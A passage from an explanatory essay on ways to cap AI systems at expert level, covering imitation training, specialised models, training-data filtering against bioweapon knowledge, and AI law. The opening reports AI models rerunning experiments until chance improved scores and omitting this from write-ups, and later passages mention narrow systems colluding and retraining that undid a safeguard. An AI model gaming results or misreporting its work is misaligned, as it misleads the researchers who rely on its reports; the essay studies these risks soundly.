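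Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results, but their write-ups hardly mentioned it. Two newer models couldn't fully match the human paper, even though it was probably in their training data. So in October 2026, these models were below the best people in at least one important part of AI research. They may still be very useful. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI could be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

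If developers trained a breadth-only system further, it would probably surpass experts first in fields where checking results is quick and easy. Computer hacking is one such field, because a program can check immediately whether an attack gained access. Persuasion may be another, if a company rewards a model whenever a customer buys something. Progress would be slower in biology, because cells take days to grow, and in military strategy, because a plan may not get a fair test for decades.

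### Would a pure imitator stay where it is?

Perhaps developers could keep the limit by training the AI only to imitate people and never rewarding it for results. In an online discussion about using imitation to build safer AI, one critic argued that a pure imitator would stay less capable than supporters of the approach imagine. The critic said imitation can copy a snapshot of a person, but not how a person works out new things over weeks and months. A language model can learn a little from the text in its prompt, but far less than an engineer learns by spending a year on a problem.

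The critic suggested a test with chess, where players have a numerical rating and a grandmaster's is about 2500:

1. Let a program improve through self-play until its rating reaches 2500, then stop.
2. Save copies of the program from every stage of its improvement.
3. Train a second model to predict how each copy differs from the one before.
4. Ask the second model to continue the sequence until the rating reaches 3500, using prediction alone, with no further games and no changes to its parameters.

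The critic was sure this would fail, because the only practical way to find out what a learning process will discover is to run it. The critic thought that predicting the next century of human science from the last one would fail for the same reason.

A supporter of imitation replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person must learn too. In the supporter's view, today's imitators are bad at this because their algorithms are poor, and better ones could imitate people for longer, including how they change their minds. The supporter agreed that text in a prompt probably isn't enough and that the model's parameters may have to change as it works.

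That concession matters more for safety than the rest of the dispute, because if the parameters change as the model works, something has to determine how they change. The critic described a program that learns to play Pac-Man by copying people who are kind to the ghosts. If its developer then lets it learn by trying to raise its score, it will quickly stop being kind to them. The supporter wanted imitation to guide the changes as well, which would avoid the problem, but nobody in the discussion could name a system that works this way.

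If the critic is right, a pure imitator would keep to the limit quite well, apart from modest gains from averaging out its demonstrators' mistakes. But it would gradually fall behind the experts unless its developer kept training it on their new writing.

### The pressure to go further

A company that stops at imitation gives up the methods that produced this autumn's proofs. Leike and colleagues expected in 2018 that imitation wouldn't stay competitive, and Conjecture concedes that its own plan is the slower path. A customer who wants a proof, a working program or a new drug will usually buy the system that is better at producing one, though some may prefer the safer product, just as some people pay more for a safer car. Aguirre describes the prize as a large share of the world's economic output, which is about $100 trillion a year. He thinks governments are racing too, because they fear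 a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

The extra training would also be fairly easy to add. The expensive part of building a breadth-only system is giving it the knowledge, and anyone with the model's weights already has that. If the developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, the limit holds only if everyone who gets a copy chooses not to add the training.

Even a developer who wanted to keep the limit would have trouble checking whether a model stayed within it. Suppose a model exactly ties the best expert in each of 300 fields, and each field's test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the model is ahead. About 15 tests would then raise false alarms. Making the tests less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but the tests would then miss some cases where the model really is ahead. A system that learns as it works would be even harder to test, because nobody could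 know how good it would become at computer security, for example, until it had studied the subject for a long time.

### Building systems that know less

If developers can't be relied on to limit how skilled an AI is in each field, they might limit how many fields it covers instead. Carlsmith argues that automating a wide range of tasks doesn't require one system that can do all of them. A system that is excellent at cancer research but can't hack, persuade, invest or plan a war seems much less dangerous than one that can do everything, and it should be about as good at curing cancer. Specialised products also tend to work better. For example, the torch and camera in a phone are worse than the best standalone ones.

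Specialising has costs, though, and Carlsmith lists several:

- **Flexibility.** A company that redesigns its product may need a new specialised system, while a general one could adapt. Employers also value people with wide abilities, such as chief executives and good personal assistants.
- **Efficiency.** Building and storing ten systems may cost more than building one, which is why people carry a phone instead of a torch, a camera and a microphone.
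- **Coordination.** One assistant who handles email, travel and the diary is easier to work with than three.
- **Training data.** There are too few examples of designing a railway system to train a model on those alone. The practical route may be to train a general model first and specialise it later.

The last of these seems the most serious to anyone who wants to prevent broad systems, because the general model has to exist before anybody can specialise it. Specialised systems can also be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that a system that can only break into computers and copy itself could spread very widely, and one skilled only in biology could design a new virus. Specialising makes it easier to improve a system at one job, so the system may even become more capable at that job while losing breadth. People can also use separate models together, so a collection of narrow systems may have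 much of the breadth that each one lacks.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways to make a narrow agent. A developer can train it on limited data for one task, or *distil* it from a general model by training a smaller model to reproduce the general model's answers on that task alone. They would also restrict what the agent can do, so that one built for drug discovery could operate the laboratory's robots and nothing else. A separate system such as their Scientist AI could check its actions for likely harm. They don't think this would remove the risk entirely, and they warn that narrow systems could collude with each other.

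An agent for drug discovery does not need to know how to manipulate people or break into a bank's computers. Leaving that knowledge out of its training data would make it much less capable of causing trouble if it ever got the wrong goals, but this might be hard to do. Novels, emails, advertisements and grant applications all contain persuasion, so a model that has read enough to understand ordinary instructions has probably learned a good deal about it. Hacking similarly overlaps with ordinary programming, since someone who knows how to repair a security flaw usually knows how to exploit it.

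### Removing knowledge from the training data

Some subjects are easier to leave out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models with knowledge of most of biology but not the parts related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, and filtered the text for some of the models.

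The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first let through any document with fewer than two words from a list of suspicious terms, which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then decide which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the first stage caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

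O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

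The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific papers. Developers usually add safeguards after training, and further training can typically undo those within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it was enough to break one of the leading safeguards added after training.

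O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many, because somebody who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They expect the shortage of good material to be a bigger obstacle. The dataset and questions they borrowed had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplies it. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that the person could have read the passage without the model's help, so the model may not add much. That reply is weaker for a model that knows many fields. Someone who finds a virology paper may not understand it, or may not see what it means for a problem in chemistry, but such a model is good at connecting the two. It might also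 infer some of the missing facts from neighbouring subjects, as one model inferred that "City 50337" was Paris.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. It could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give only trusted researchers, such as those at a vaccine laboratory, access to a database that contains it. The model would then cover more subjects for those researchers than for other users.

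Two newer studies improve on the filter, though on smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This did less damage to other knowledge, and it worked better as the models grew. Their largest model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Any filter lets some dangerous text through, so Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, steered knowledge of the dangerous subject into one set of parameters during training and then deleted those parameters.

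Nobody has published a comparable test on a model as capable as today's best. It is also unclear how many subjects filtering works for. When other researchers filtered toxic language out of training data, some of the resulting models were easier to prompt into producing it than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. If they are right, filtering should limit what a model knows about virology but not how well it persuades.

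Filtering also leaves nearly all of a system's breadth in place. Removing one field of 300 eliminates only 299 of the 44,850 possible pairs of fields, but those could be the pairs that matter. In the earlier three-stage plan, losing expert advice in one of the two fields would cut the group's chance of success to a fifth.

### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, uses breadth as one of its criteria for regulating AI. It defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. A breadth-only system would qualify, so its developer would have to document how the model works and publish a summary of the training data. A program that only plays Go would not qualify, even if it played better than any human.

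The Act puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The test for systemic risk compares a model with the most advanced AI models, not with people. As the best models pull further ahead of human experts, a system that only matches those experts could fall below the standard. However, the Act also presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a breadth-only system would probably need more than that. Whether or not the system is classed as a systemic risk, the developer may still build and sell it.

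In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would almost certainly not cover a breadth-only system, unless tasks that combine several fields count and "all humans" means individuals rather than teams.

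A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 might draw the line much lower. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. On a plain reading, this includes a breadth-only system, because matching is enough. However, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), a news report, describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under that wording, a system that only matches people would not be banned.

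The summary also doesn't specify which humans AI should be compared with. If the standard is an ordinary adult, the ban might cover chatbots people already use, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If the standard is the best expert in each field, the leading models may still fall short on tasks that need judgment.

The bill's definition would also cover a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so a developer couldn't escape the ban by leaving out the last stage of training. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how broad its abilities are. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill hasn't become law, and Cappelletti reports that it has little chance in the current Congress.

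A limit based on counting fields or comparing a model with experts would be open to legal dispute. Computing power is easier to measure. Aguirre would set hard caps on the computing power used to train a model and to run it, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. Only a few companies make those chips, so governments would have few firms to inspect. A cap on training would limit a model's breadth and depth together. A cap on running would limit its speed and the number of copies, but a single broad copy could still answer questions.

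The table shows how each measure would affect the three worries about a breadth-only system, assuming that somebody enforces it.

| Measure | An accurate picture of power | Help with harms that need several fields | Leverage no single expert has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, with no reward for results | Leaves the knowledge, but doesn't train the system to plan with it | No effect, because the user supplies the intention | Keeps each skill near the level of the best expert, but allows many copies |
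| Specialised systems | Most of them would know little about politics or institutions | Strong, if an attacker can use only one of them | Strong, unless people use the systems together |
| Restrictions on what a system can do | Leaves the picture, but makes it harder to act on | Weak, because advice may be enough | Strong for a system acting alone, weaker for its owner |
| Removing dangerous text from training data | Weak, because ordinary books and news describe power | Strong in the missing subject, until somebody supplies the material | Little effect |
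| Caps on computing power for running models | No effect | Weak, because one copy can advise an attacker | Limits speed and copies, but not breadth |
| EU AI Act | No limit on knowledge, but possible duties to assess the risk | Duties to assess and reduce the risk, if the model counts as a systemic risk | No direct limit |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Probably wouldn't apply | Probably wouldn't apply | Probably wouldn't apply |
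| The Sanders and Casar bill | Bans the system, if "match" is in the final wording | The same, though narrow systems could still help | The same, though narrow systems could still work together |
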